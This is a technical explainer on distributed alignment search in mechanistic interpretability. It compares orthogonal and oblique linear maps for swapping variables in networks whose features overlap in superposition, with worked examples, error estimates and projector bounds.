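# Orthogonal and Oblique Linear Maps for Intervening on Features in Superposition

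## Swapping variables in a network whose features overlap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a neural network computes with a given variable, such as "the first two words are the same" or "how many items have appeared so far". It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. DAS searches a network's internal state for parts that act as the variables of a simple algorithm, and it only considers parts that are perpendicular to one another. Research on superposition suggests instead that a network stores many properties of its input along overlapping directions.

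An activation is a network's internal state at one layer and one position while it processes one input. It is a vector h of d numbers, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. In the simplest networks, each number is the output of one neuron, so each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin.

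### Swaps and a small network for "and"

A swap, or interchange intervention, tests whether a trained network carries out a certain simple algorithm. Correct outputs can't confirm this, because many algorithms produce the same outputs. The quantities that the algorithm computes on the way from input to output are its high-level variables, and a swap tests whether a part of the network's activation holds one of them. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces that part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's, and lets the network continue from there. If that part holds the variable, the output should match what the algorithm returns when it runs on the base with that variable set to its value on the source. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce the matching output.

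Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical "and". The algorithm copies the first input p into a variable V1 and the second input q into a variable V2, then returns "V1 and V2". The network has two hidden neurons, H1 and H2, and answers "true" when H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero. Its weights turn the input by 20 degrees:

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

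H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

Here 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network answers all four possible inputs correctly.

| Input (p, q) | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Matching H1 to V1 and H2 to V2 fails because p affects both H1 and H2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V1 in the algorithm changes it from false to true while V2 stays true, so the output should become true. Swapping H1 in the network raises it to 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94, which gives a score of −0.26 and an output of false. According to the two formulas, switching p on adds 0.94 to H1 and 0.34 to H2, but the swap changes only H1. The missing 0.34 is the whole difference between −0.26 and the network's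 score of 0.08 on (1, 1).

This is the only one of the sixteen pairs of base and source on which swapping H1 gives the wrong answer, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. That figure overstates how good the guess is, since a swap that changed nothing would score 12/16 because the algorithm's answer stays the same on 12 of the pairs. Swapping H2 in place of V2 also fails on one pair, with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1).

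Geiger and colleagues rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before swapping. The rotated layer has coordinates Y1 and Y2, and because the network is linear up to this point, Y1 equals p and Y2 equals q. For the pair that failed earlier, swapping Y1 changes (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, the same values the network produces for the input (1, 1), so it outputs "true". Every other swap succeeds too. The network already implemented the algorithm, and the first test failed only because it swapped values along the neurons' own axes.

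### How DAS finds the rotation

In the "and" network the right angle is known in advance. In a trained network nobody knows it, and with hundreds of dimensions there are far too many rotations to try one by one. DAS learns the rotation from the outcomes of swaps. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it rotates the space (or reflects it) without stretching it.
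2. In the rotated base vector, replace the first k coordinates with those of the rotated source vector. When the hypothesis has several variables, each has its own block of coordinates and can take its value from its own source.
3. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, which returns it to the original axes, and let the network continue to its output.
4. Compare that output with the algorithm's output under the corresponding swap, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the two agree more often.

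Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights frozen. The training signal in step 4 is a counterfactual output, which the algorithm predicts for a combination of values that may not appear in either input. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates k for each variable.

A research note, *What is DAS doing?*, works through a four-dimensional example in which the variable occupies the second and third coordinates of the activation. R moves those two coordinates to the front, the swap overwrites them, and R⁻¹ puts them back in place, so the result has the base's first and fourth numbers and the source's second and third. Replacing the base's component in the chosen subspace with the source's gives the same result without a rotation. DAS therefore effectively learns a subspace, since the choice of axes within it doesn't affect the swap.

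DAS can greatly outperform neuron-by-neuron tests. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a hierarchical equality task, in which it receives four objects w, x, y and z and decides whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". Their hypothesis had two high-level variables, one for each inner equality. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, where chance is 50%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best, and the neuron-aligned assignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, DAS stayed close to chance.

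A perfect score still leaves some room for interpretation. In a second experiment, the team studied BERT, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. DAS reached 100% IIA for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second". A further rotation within the subspace DAS had found then split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two identities separately, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between the words.

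The DAS paper's general definition of a distributed swap allows R to be any invertible function and requires only that the variables occupy perpendicular blocks of coordinates after R is applied. Any assignment of different coordinates to different variables meets this condition. Geiger and colleagues then restrict R to rotations, for which standard software has convenient training methods. Rotations preserve angles, so the blocks must also be perpendicular in the original activation. The restriction therefore adds an assumption about how the network arranges its variables, which the general definition does not make.

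The assumption holds for the "and" network. Switching p on moves the hidden layer by (0.94, 0.34), switching q on moves it by (−0.34, 0.94), and these vectors are orthogonal. The theory of superposition gives reasons to doubt that the assumption holds in larger networks.

### Features as directions that overlap

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", whose value z adds z times a fixed vector to the activation. That fixed vector is the feature's representation vector, a. With n features the activation is a weighted sum:

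h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

The working assumption that an activation is a sum of feature vectors has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it has limits. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector added to the activation to change a model's behaviour. Adding it at four different lengths steered a language model on four different tasks. If activations were simply sums of features, a longer vector would only add more of the same feature. Orthogonal and oblique maps are both linear, so both depend on the sum being a fair approximation in the part of the network under study.

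A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular vectors, so a layer could hold no more than d features if their representation vectors had to be perpendicular. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed it happening in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network was trained to compress five feature values into two numbers and then recover all five. Its last step was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of features it stored depended on sparsity, meaning how often a feature is zero. When the features were nonzero on most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%,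 it stored all five, with their representation vectors arranged as a regular pentagon.

Sparsity matters because overlap does harm only when overlapping features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the smallest possible example, in which a single number must store two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A network could keep one feature and treat the other as always absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store z₁ − z₂ and use a ReLU to read the positive side as the first feature and the negative side as the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel, so the expected squared error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. For p = 0.1, the two errors are 0.10 and 0.02. With five independent features,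 two or more are active together on 81% of inputs if each is active on half of all inputs, but on only 8% if each is active on a tenth.

Reading a feature back requires a second vector. A probe vector b is a direction whose dot product with the activation gives a reading of the feature's value. Putting the sum for h into that dot product separates the reading for feature i into two parts:

bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ + Σ (bᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ, with the sum running over all other features j

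The first part is the signal, and the second is interference, the change in one feature's reading that other features cause. In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and vectors two steps apart are separated by 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.81. If the network uses each representation vector as its own probe vector, an input with only one feature active, at value 1, produces false readings of 0.31 for two other features and −0.81 for the remaining two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU can also remove the positive ones, but it shrinks the true reading. Rearranging the vectors cannot eliminate the overlap. According to a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the squared dot products of n unit vectors in d dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs of different vectors, total at least n(n − d)/d.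 For five vectors in a plane, the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon achieves.

When features overlap, a feature's probe vector usually should not point the same way as its representation vector. Suppose two features have representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a₁ is also the probe vector for the first feature, the reading is z₁ + 0.6z₂. The vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to a₂ and has a dot product of 1 with a₁, so its reading is z₁ alone. If the representation vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, each can serve as its own probe vector, because its dot product with the others is zero. A rotation relies on this property because it uses each coordinate axis both to read a variable and to write it.

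In spaces with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of vectors that fit with every pair nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, however, a companion bound in the survey implies that the largest overlap is at least 0.015, or an angle of about 89 degrees. One interference term of that size is negligible, but an activation may contain many at once. Real features may also be spread less evenly than in the best possible arrangement.

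Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not always indicate superposition. Each neuron in the "and" network responded to both inputs. But two perpendicular features do not interfere with each other, even when they lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, and rotating the axes recovers both without loss. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between representation vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and exclude polysemanticity that a rotation can remove. On this definition, the original demonstration of DAS corrected for misaligned axes in a network without superposition.

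### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

The evidence on single neurons shifted in late 2026. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic's fellowship programme found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the vision model that supplied its best-known examples.

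These findings concern the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, defines neurons as these units. A transformer, the standard design for language models, also has a residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The stream has no neurons, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as lacking a privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another.

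Even if every MLP neuron has a single meaning, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream can overlap. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. In the terms used above, a neuron with a single meaning is a feature, and its fixed vector is a representation vector. Llama-3.1-8B, which they examine, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A single layer therefore has more than three times as many vectors as the stream has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

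Researchers who disagree about whether MLP neurons are in superposition largely agree that features overlap in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the low-dimensional stream and interfere there. An earlier informal note, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describes features as packed more densely in the stream than in the MLP output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that neurons are in superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. None of this work measures the angle between any two particular variables, but it removes the main reason to expect a right angle.

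Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, observed that an orthogonal transformation may recover all of a network's features when there are fewer features than dimensions, but that none can when there are more. A typical DAS experiment looks for only two or three variables in a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so each variable could easily have its own perpendicular subspace. But the network may have stored those variables in directions that aren't perpendicular, and the rotation DAS uses cannot change the angles between them. *What is DAS doing?* mentions an attempt to loosen the rotation so that it can also stretch the space, and raises the question of whether the result would be a kind of oblique projection. How much does a swap lose when DAS imposes perpendicular subspaces on variables that overlap, and would a map without that restriction recover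 the loss?

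## What orthogonal and oblique swaps do to overlapping features

The rotation in DAS is an orthogonal map, so its variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. An oblique map is an invertible linear map whose variables may occupy subspaces at other angles. The same formula describes swaps under both maps and shows where overlap causes an error.

### One formula for every linear swap

Let W be the matrix of the map, and let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that the swap replaces and a 0 for every other coordinate. After the exchange, the coordinates are DWh_source + (I − D)Wh_base, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Multiplying by W⁻¹ returns to the network's own axes, and rearranging the terms gives:

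h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), with P = W⁻¹DW

P is a projector, meaning PP = P, because W and W⁻¹ cancel in the middle of the product and DD = D. A projector keeps one subspace, its range, and deletes another, its kernel. A swap therefore takes the difference between the two activations, deletes part of it and adds the rest to the base.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats swaps of single neurons, attention heads and whole layers as special cases of swapping a subspace. In the formula, setting W = I swaps individual neurons, and setting P = I swaps the whole activation. When a hypothesis has several variables, each has its own projector, and the multi-source swap that Geiger and colleagues define sums P₁(h_source1 − h_base), P₂(h_source2 − h_base) and so on. Each projector maps the ranges of all the others to zero.

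For a variable with one coordinate, the projector reduces to two vectors. Let b be the row of W that computes the coordinate, and let a be the matching column of W⁻¹. Their dot product is 1, and the swap becomes:

h_new = h_base + (b·(h_source − h_base)) a

The swap uses b to measure how much the variable differs between the two inputs, then adds that amount to the base along a. With k coordinates, k rows measure the differences and k columns give the directions along which they are added. The columns span the range of P, and its kernel contains everything perpendicular to the rows. The swap depends on W only through this range and kernel. Stretching the selected coordinates, mixing them with one another, or invertibly mixing the unselected coordinates changes W but not P.

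The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the columns of W⁻¹ are the rows of W, and the swap must read and write with the same vectors. For example, *ReFT* (2024), which adapts language models by editing their activations, gives a formula for DAS that adds Rᵀ(Rh_source − Rh_base) to the base. The rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, so P = RᵀR. The kernel of such a projector is always perpendicular to its range.

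Let w be the gradient of an output score, the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) derives that, to a first approximation, an orthogonal swap along a unit vector u changes the score by (w·u)(u·(h_source − h_base)). The first factor measures how strongly a step along u changes the score, and the second measures how much h_source and h_base differ along u. An orthogonal map has to use the same u to read this difference and to change the output.

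An oblique projector removes that link. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) defines it by a target subspace and a reference subspace. The projector leaves vectors in the target unchanged and sends vectors in the reference to zero, even those that are not perpendicular to the target. The paper uses it to divide a network's predictions among its input features, not to swap activations, but a swap needs the same property. If the reference contains the other features' representation vectors, changes in those features do not affect the reading.

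### Counting the free parameters

*Randomized Biorthogonalization Through a Two-Sided Gram-Schmidt Process* (Grigori, Piccinini and Simunec, 2025) gives the standard formulas for both projectors. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the range, the orthogonal projector is AAᵀ. The oblique projector is A(BᵀA)⁻¹Bᵀ, where B is a second matrix whose columns are the vectors used to take dot products with the input. An oblique projector is therefore determined by two subspaces, its range and the span of B's columns, while an orthogonal projector is determined by its range alone.

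Specifying a direction in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers, since its length doesn't matter. An orthogonal swap for a one-dimensional variable therefore has d − 1 free parameters, and an oblique swap has 2(d − 1). For a k-dimensional variable, the k vectors that span the range contain kd numbers, but k² of them only determine the basis within the subspace, which leaves k(d − k) for an orthogonal swap. An oblique swap needs another k(d − k) to specify the projector's kernel, for a total of 2k(d − k).

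In a 4,096-dimensional activation, a one-dimensional variable has 4,095 free parameters under an orthogonal map and 8,190 under an oblique one. For a 64-dimensional variable, the counts are 258,048 for an orthogonal map and 516,096 for an oblique one. A full rotation matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters and a general matrix about 16.8 million, but most of these only choose axes that do not affect the swap of a single variable.

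Even a factor of two in parameters allows training to find a map that reads one property of the input and writes along an unrelated direction that happens to move the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the false matches that this can produce.

### Two overlapping features, worked by hand

The two features in the earlier example, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), overlap with a cosine of 0.6. That example also used the probe vector b₁ = (1, −0.75), which measures only feature 1. The corresponding probe vector for feature 2 alone is b₂ = (0, 1.25).

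Suppose the base contains only feature 2 and the source only feature 1, each at value 1. The base activation is (0.6, 0.8), the source activation is (1, 0), and the source minus the base is (0.4, −0.8). Swapping feature 1 should add it to the base and leave feature 2 unchanged, giving feature values (1, 1) and the activation a₁ + a₂ = (1.6, 0.8).

An orthogonal swap along a₁ keeps only the horizontal part of the difference, (0.4, 0), and produces the activation (1, 0.8). Applying the two probe vectors to this activation gives (0.4, 1), so feature 2 is intact but feature 1 has reached only 0.4. Between base and source, feature 1 rises by 1 and feature 2 falls by 1. The fall in feature 2 lowers the component along a₁ by 0.6, so the swap adds a net change of only 0.4.

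Using the direction of b₁ instead makes the swap read feature 1 correctly, but writing along that direction also changes feature 2. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with the difference is 0.8, so the swap adds 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48) and produces (1.24, 0.32). The feature values are now (1, 0.4). Feature 1 is correct, but the step along b₁ has also lowered feature 2, because it contains a negative amount of that feature.

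The oblique swap reads with b₁ and writes with a₁. The reading is 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the swap adds 1 × a₁. The new activation is (1.6, 0.8), and the feature values are (1, 1), as they should be.

In the example, each orthogonal swap leaves one feature wrong by 0.6, which is the cosine c between the feature vectors a₁ and a₂. The dot product of a₁ with the difference between source and base is δ₁ + cδ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the two features from base to source. An orthogonal swap along a₁ therefore leaves feature 1 wrong by cδ₂. The exact probe vector for feature 1 is b₁ = (a₁ − ca₂)/(1 − c²), and an orthogonal swap along it adds δ₁(a₁ − ca₂), which leaves feature 2 wrong by −cδ₁. Since δ₁ is 1 and δ₂ is −1 in the example, both errors are −0.6.

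Other pairs of inputs produce different errors from the same two directions:

| Base features | Source features | Correct result | Orthogonal along a₁ | Orthogonal along b₁ | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (1, −0.6) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |

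As the last row shows, a swap along a₁ is exact when feature 2 has the same value in both inputs, because the shared part cancels in the difference. A test set whose pairs differ only in the target variable would therefore show no error from overlap, at least for this direction. To detect that error, the test set must include pairs that also differ in other variables.

No other orthogonal swap gives the correct result for the first pair. The required change, a₁, has length 1, but the difference between the activations has length 0.89, and an orthogonal projector never lengthens a vector. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, the result of an orthogonal swap always lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base activation to the source activation. With two features, the correct result lies on that sphere only when cδ₁δ₂ = 0, which means that the features don't overlap or at least one of them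 has the same value in both inputs. Swapping more coordinates doesn't help, because the result stays on the same sphere.

The oblique swap can reach the correct point because it can lengthen the difference, but for the same reason it can amplify noise. It also requires a vector b₁ that is perpendicular to every representation vector except a₁, and such a vector may not exist in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions.

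### Many small overlaps

Two features with a cosine of 0.6 overlap far more than most pairs in a large model should. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is because we can choose axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the dot product equal to the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Trained networks can show the same scaling. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between strongly represented features shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, although weakly represented features can overlap more.

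In an orthogonal swap along a₁, other features that differ between base and source add error to the reading. If n other features each differ by one unit, up or down, each contributes plus or minus its overlap with a₁. If these terms are independent, their variances add up to n/d, so the error has a standard deviation of √(n/d). With n = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 10/64, or about 0.16 of the change that the swap should make.

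If later layers count a feature as present above 0.5 and absent below it, only an error of more than 0.5 in the wrong direction does harm. Treating the total error as normally distributed gives a rough idea of how often that happens in 4,096 dimensions:

| Other features that differ | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5% |
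| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

This estimate depends on the number of features that differ between the two inputs, which a researcher can partly control by choosing similar inputs. It also depends on the network's width, but not on the total number of features the network stores. In BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, 100 differing features would give a standard deviation of 0.36 and cross the threshold about 8% of the time.

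According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic features, a feature's largest overlap with any other shrinks as 1/√d, like the typical overlap, and grows only slowly with the number of features. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this largest overlap averages about 0.15, roughly four times the typical one. Even the best arrangement of the vectors hardly lowers it. If a variable's closest neighbour also changes between base and source, that neighbour alone can cause a noticeable error in the variable.

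The square-root estimate fails when errors tend to point the same way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference behaves like unstructured noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated. Correlated features can be arranged so that interference reinforces the signal, which may help the network read them. In a swap, this arrangement makes the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 in the same direction produce an error of 1.6, which is ten times the random estimate of 0.16 and larger than the change the swap was meant to make. Related features often change together between real sentences, so the random estimate may be too low for language models.

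Overlap also affects what a swap writes, but this effect is spread across many features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) analyses a model that reads every feature with its own representation vector. In this model, changing feature j by δ disturbs the other readings by amounts whose squares add up to δ² times the sum of the squared overlaps with feature j. For 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions and δ = 1, that total is about 24, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.016 per reading. The same disturbance occurs whenever feature j is active on an ordinary input, so a swap that writes exactly a₁ adds nothing unusual. The swap's reading error is more serious because it combines contributions from many features in one number.

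Miller and colleagues' bound on the error in the model's output allows a similar comparison. If K features are active with variance σ², the bound is proportional to Kσ² + δ². The first term is interference that existed before the intervention. With 20 active features and σ² = δ² = 1, it makes up 20/21 of the sum, or about 95%.

They also tested whether less overlap makes interventions cleaner. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They penalised overlap between the dictionary's vectors, inserted the SAE halfway through the language model Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. Then they replaced the features for first names in mathematical word problems with other features. For example, replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" made the model write about Aquaman and still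 reach the right answer, 624. Stronger penalties gave more isolated interventions without a significant loss of mathematical accuracy. Because the procedure changes the model, the results are weak evidence of how well swaps would work in the original, but they support the claim that overlap makes interventions affect other features.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of interference that the network itself has to handle. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is active and the network has to distinguish it from the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the network has to distinguish the combination from one feature at a higher strength.

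Suppose a later layer uses a₁ as its probe for feature 1 in the worked example. Feature 1 alone gives a reading of 1, while feature 2 alone gives a false reading of 0.6. Subtracting 0.8 and applying a ReLU turns these into 0.2 and 0, which removes the alternating interference. When both features are active, the reading is 1.6 and the same operation gives 0.8, so feature 1 appears four times as strong even though it hasn't changed. To give the same answer in both cases, the layer would have to treat readings of 1 and 1.6 alike while still rejecting 0.6, which a single ReLU can't do.

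As features become sparser, simultaneous interference becomes less frequent much faster than alternating interference does. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the frequency of simultaneous interference falls in proportion to p², and that of alternating interference in proportion to p. Gurnee and colleagues report that in toy models, features that seldom occur together can overlap, while features that often occur together tend not to. Overlap in the network should therefore be most common between features that are rarely active at the same time.

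A swap experiment changes these frequencies. Researchers usually choose inputs so that each variable takes its values about equally often. With two yes-or-no variables, a quarter of swaps should then produce an activation with both active, however rare that combination is in ordinary data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly describes how sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but an attacker can construct inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produce.

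Even a perfect oblique swap can therefore fail. It would produce the activation (1.6, 0.8) exactly, but the network might still process it incorrectly if the two features rarely occurred together in training. The low accuracy would then come from interference in the network's later layers, and any other P that produces the same activation would have the same problem. The finding from toy models gives some reason to expect little overlap between variables that often occur together in training.

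Gurnee and colleagues argue that interference harms continuous features more than binary ones because a small value of one feature can look like a large value of an overlapping one. For example, an error of 0.4 may be harmless when a variable can only be 0 or 1, but may cause the value to be misread when it can also be 0.5.

### Errors that accuracy does not register

An error in the activation lowers IIA only if it changes the answer. The worked example shows how much error this can hide. Suppose the rest of the network treats each feature as present above 0.5, and a swap counts as correct when both features end up on the right side of that threshold. Of the sixteen pairs of base and source, an orthogonal swap along either a₁ or b₁ succeeds on twelve, while changing nothing would succeed on eight.

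The direction halfway between a₁ and b₁ is about (0.95, −0.32). For the pair that should give (1, 1), an orthogonal swap along this direction gives (0.75, 0.75). Both values are wrong by 0.25 but are on the right side of the threshold. All sixteen pairs give values on the right side, and the values closest to the threshold are 0.375 where the correct value is 0 and 0.625 where it is 1. An orthogonal map therefore reaches an IIA of 100% on two features that overlap by 0.6.

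The halfway direction works for both variables at once, because in two dimensions swapping the coordinate perpendicular to it is the same as swapping the coordinate along it with base and source exchanged. Its score stays perfect for any overlap below about 0.71. DAS trains on outputs, so it can find such a compromise without finding either feature's representation vector. High IIA under a rotation is therefore weak evidence that the network stores its variables at right angles. However, in the closest cases, a further error of 0.125 toward the wrong answer would change the result, and additional features that differ between the inputs could cause an error that large.

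Whether an error matters also depends on how later layers read the activation. After the swap along a₁ in the first pair, a layer that reads feature 1 with b₁ gets 0.4, but a layer that reads it with a₁ gets exactly 1, as it would from the source, so the error does not affect that layer. The feature values in the table describe the activation correctly, but the network may not use them in that form.

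IIA can also hide errors in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, a score that rises as the source's answer becomes relatively more likely. In one of their examples, the activations differ by (1, 0) and the gradient of the score is (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation raises the score by 1, while an orthogonal swap along the direction that bisects the angle between those two vectors raises it by 1.21. If an increase of 1 is enough to make the source's answer the more likely one, IIA counts both swaps as equal successes, even though the partial swap raises the score more.

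Language models may also suppress some errors before they reach the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated residual-stream activations by varying angles towards chosen directions, usually at layer 2, and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect in any of the six models. Rotating towards a direction that separates contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", produced a large change at a smaller angle than rotating towards a mixture of two such directions. There was no such difference between random directions and their mixtures. We would expect this pattern if the models suppress interference but preserve features.

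The pattern suggests that the distribution of a swap's error across features matters as well as its size. An error spread over many features could disappear in later layers, while one along a single feature's representation vector is more likely to survive. The reading error of an orthogonal swap along a₁ is of the second kind because it lies entirely along a₁. However, the experiment perturbed ordinary activations, and swapped activations may respond differently. The suppression is also stronger when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement, so an error that would change the answer near the output may not change it if the swap is near the input.

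## What an invertible map can separate and where it stops

The oblique swap in the two-feature example relied on a probe vector that responded only to its own feature. Every feature can have such a vector only if there are no more features than dimensions.

### Up to d independent features

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ, and let z be the list of feature values, so that h = Az. Suppose there are exactly d features and their vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Then A has an inverse, and A⁻¹h = z. Row i of A⁻¹ is the probe vector for feature i, which has a dot product of 1 with aᵢ and 0 with every other representation vector. An oblique map with W = A⁻¹ gives each feature its own coordinate, so swapping one coordinate changes only that feature, for any base and source. If there are fewer than d features,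 the remaining columns of A can be any vectors that keep all the columns linearly independent.

The angles between the vectors don't affect this argument, but they determine how much the swap can lengthen a vector. For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, the isolating probe vector b₁ = (a₁ − ρa₂)/(1 − ρ²) has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). The swap writes along the unit vector a₁, so it can lengthen a vector by up to this factor, which is the norm of its projector. The norm is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

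Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that any linear map that keeps a₁ and deletes a₂ must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Such a map sends a₁ − ρa₂, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to a₁, which has length 1. When the cosine ρ is 1 or −1, no map can meet both requirements. A map that never lengthens a vector, such as an orthogonal projector, cannot meet both exactly when ρ is nonzero. If it moves a₁ by a distance δ and leaves a remnant of a₂ of length ε, they show that δ + |ρ|ε is at least 1 − √(1 − ρ²). This lower bound is 0.2 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.86 at 0.99.

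For variables with several dimensions, *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019) gives the projector's norm as one over the sine of the smallest angle between its range and its kernel. The whole swap therefore has a large norm if the range and the kernel nearly share even one direction.

A large norm matters because activations contain more than the features under study. *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008), a signal-processing paper, warns that an oblique projection can greatly increase noise. Suppose each coordinate of h_source − h_base contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. Reading with b₁ gives noise of σ/√(1 − ρ²) and no error from feature 2. Reading with a₁, as an orthogonal swap does, gives noise of σ but adds an error of ρδ₂, where δ₂ is the change in feature 2. The oblique reading has the lower mean squared error when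 σ is below √(1 − ρ²) times the typical size of δ₂. This threshold is 0.8 times that size when the cosine ρ is 0.6, and 0.14 times that size when ρ is 0.99.

The effect of errors in estimating the vectors grows in a similar way. If the estimate of a₂ is wrong by one degree in the plane of the two vectors, the resulting probe picks up about 2% of feature 2 at a cosine of 0.6. At a cosine of 0.99, where the vectors are eight degrees apart, it picks up 11% to 14%.

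With many features, the shortest isolating probe vector has a length of one over the distance from aᵢ to the subspace that the other representation vectors span. For random unit vectors, the square of that distance averages 1 − s/d when there are s others. In 4,096 dimensions this gives:

| Other features to exclude | Typical length of the probe vector |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 |
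| 3,686 | 3.2 |
| 4,095 | 64 |

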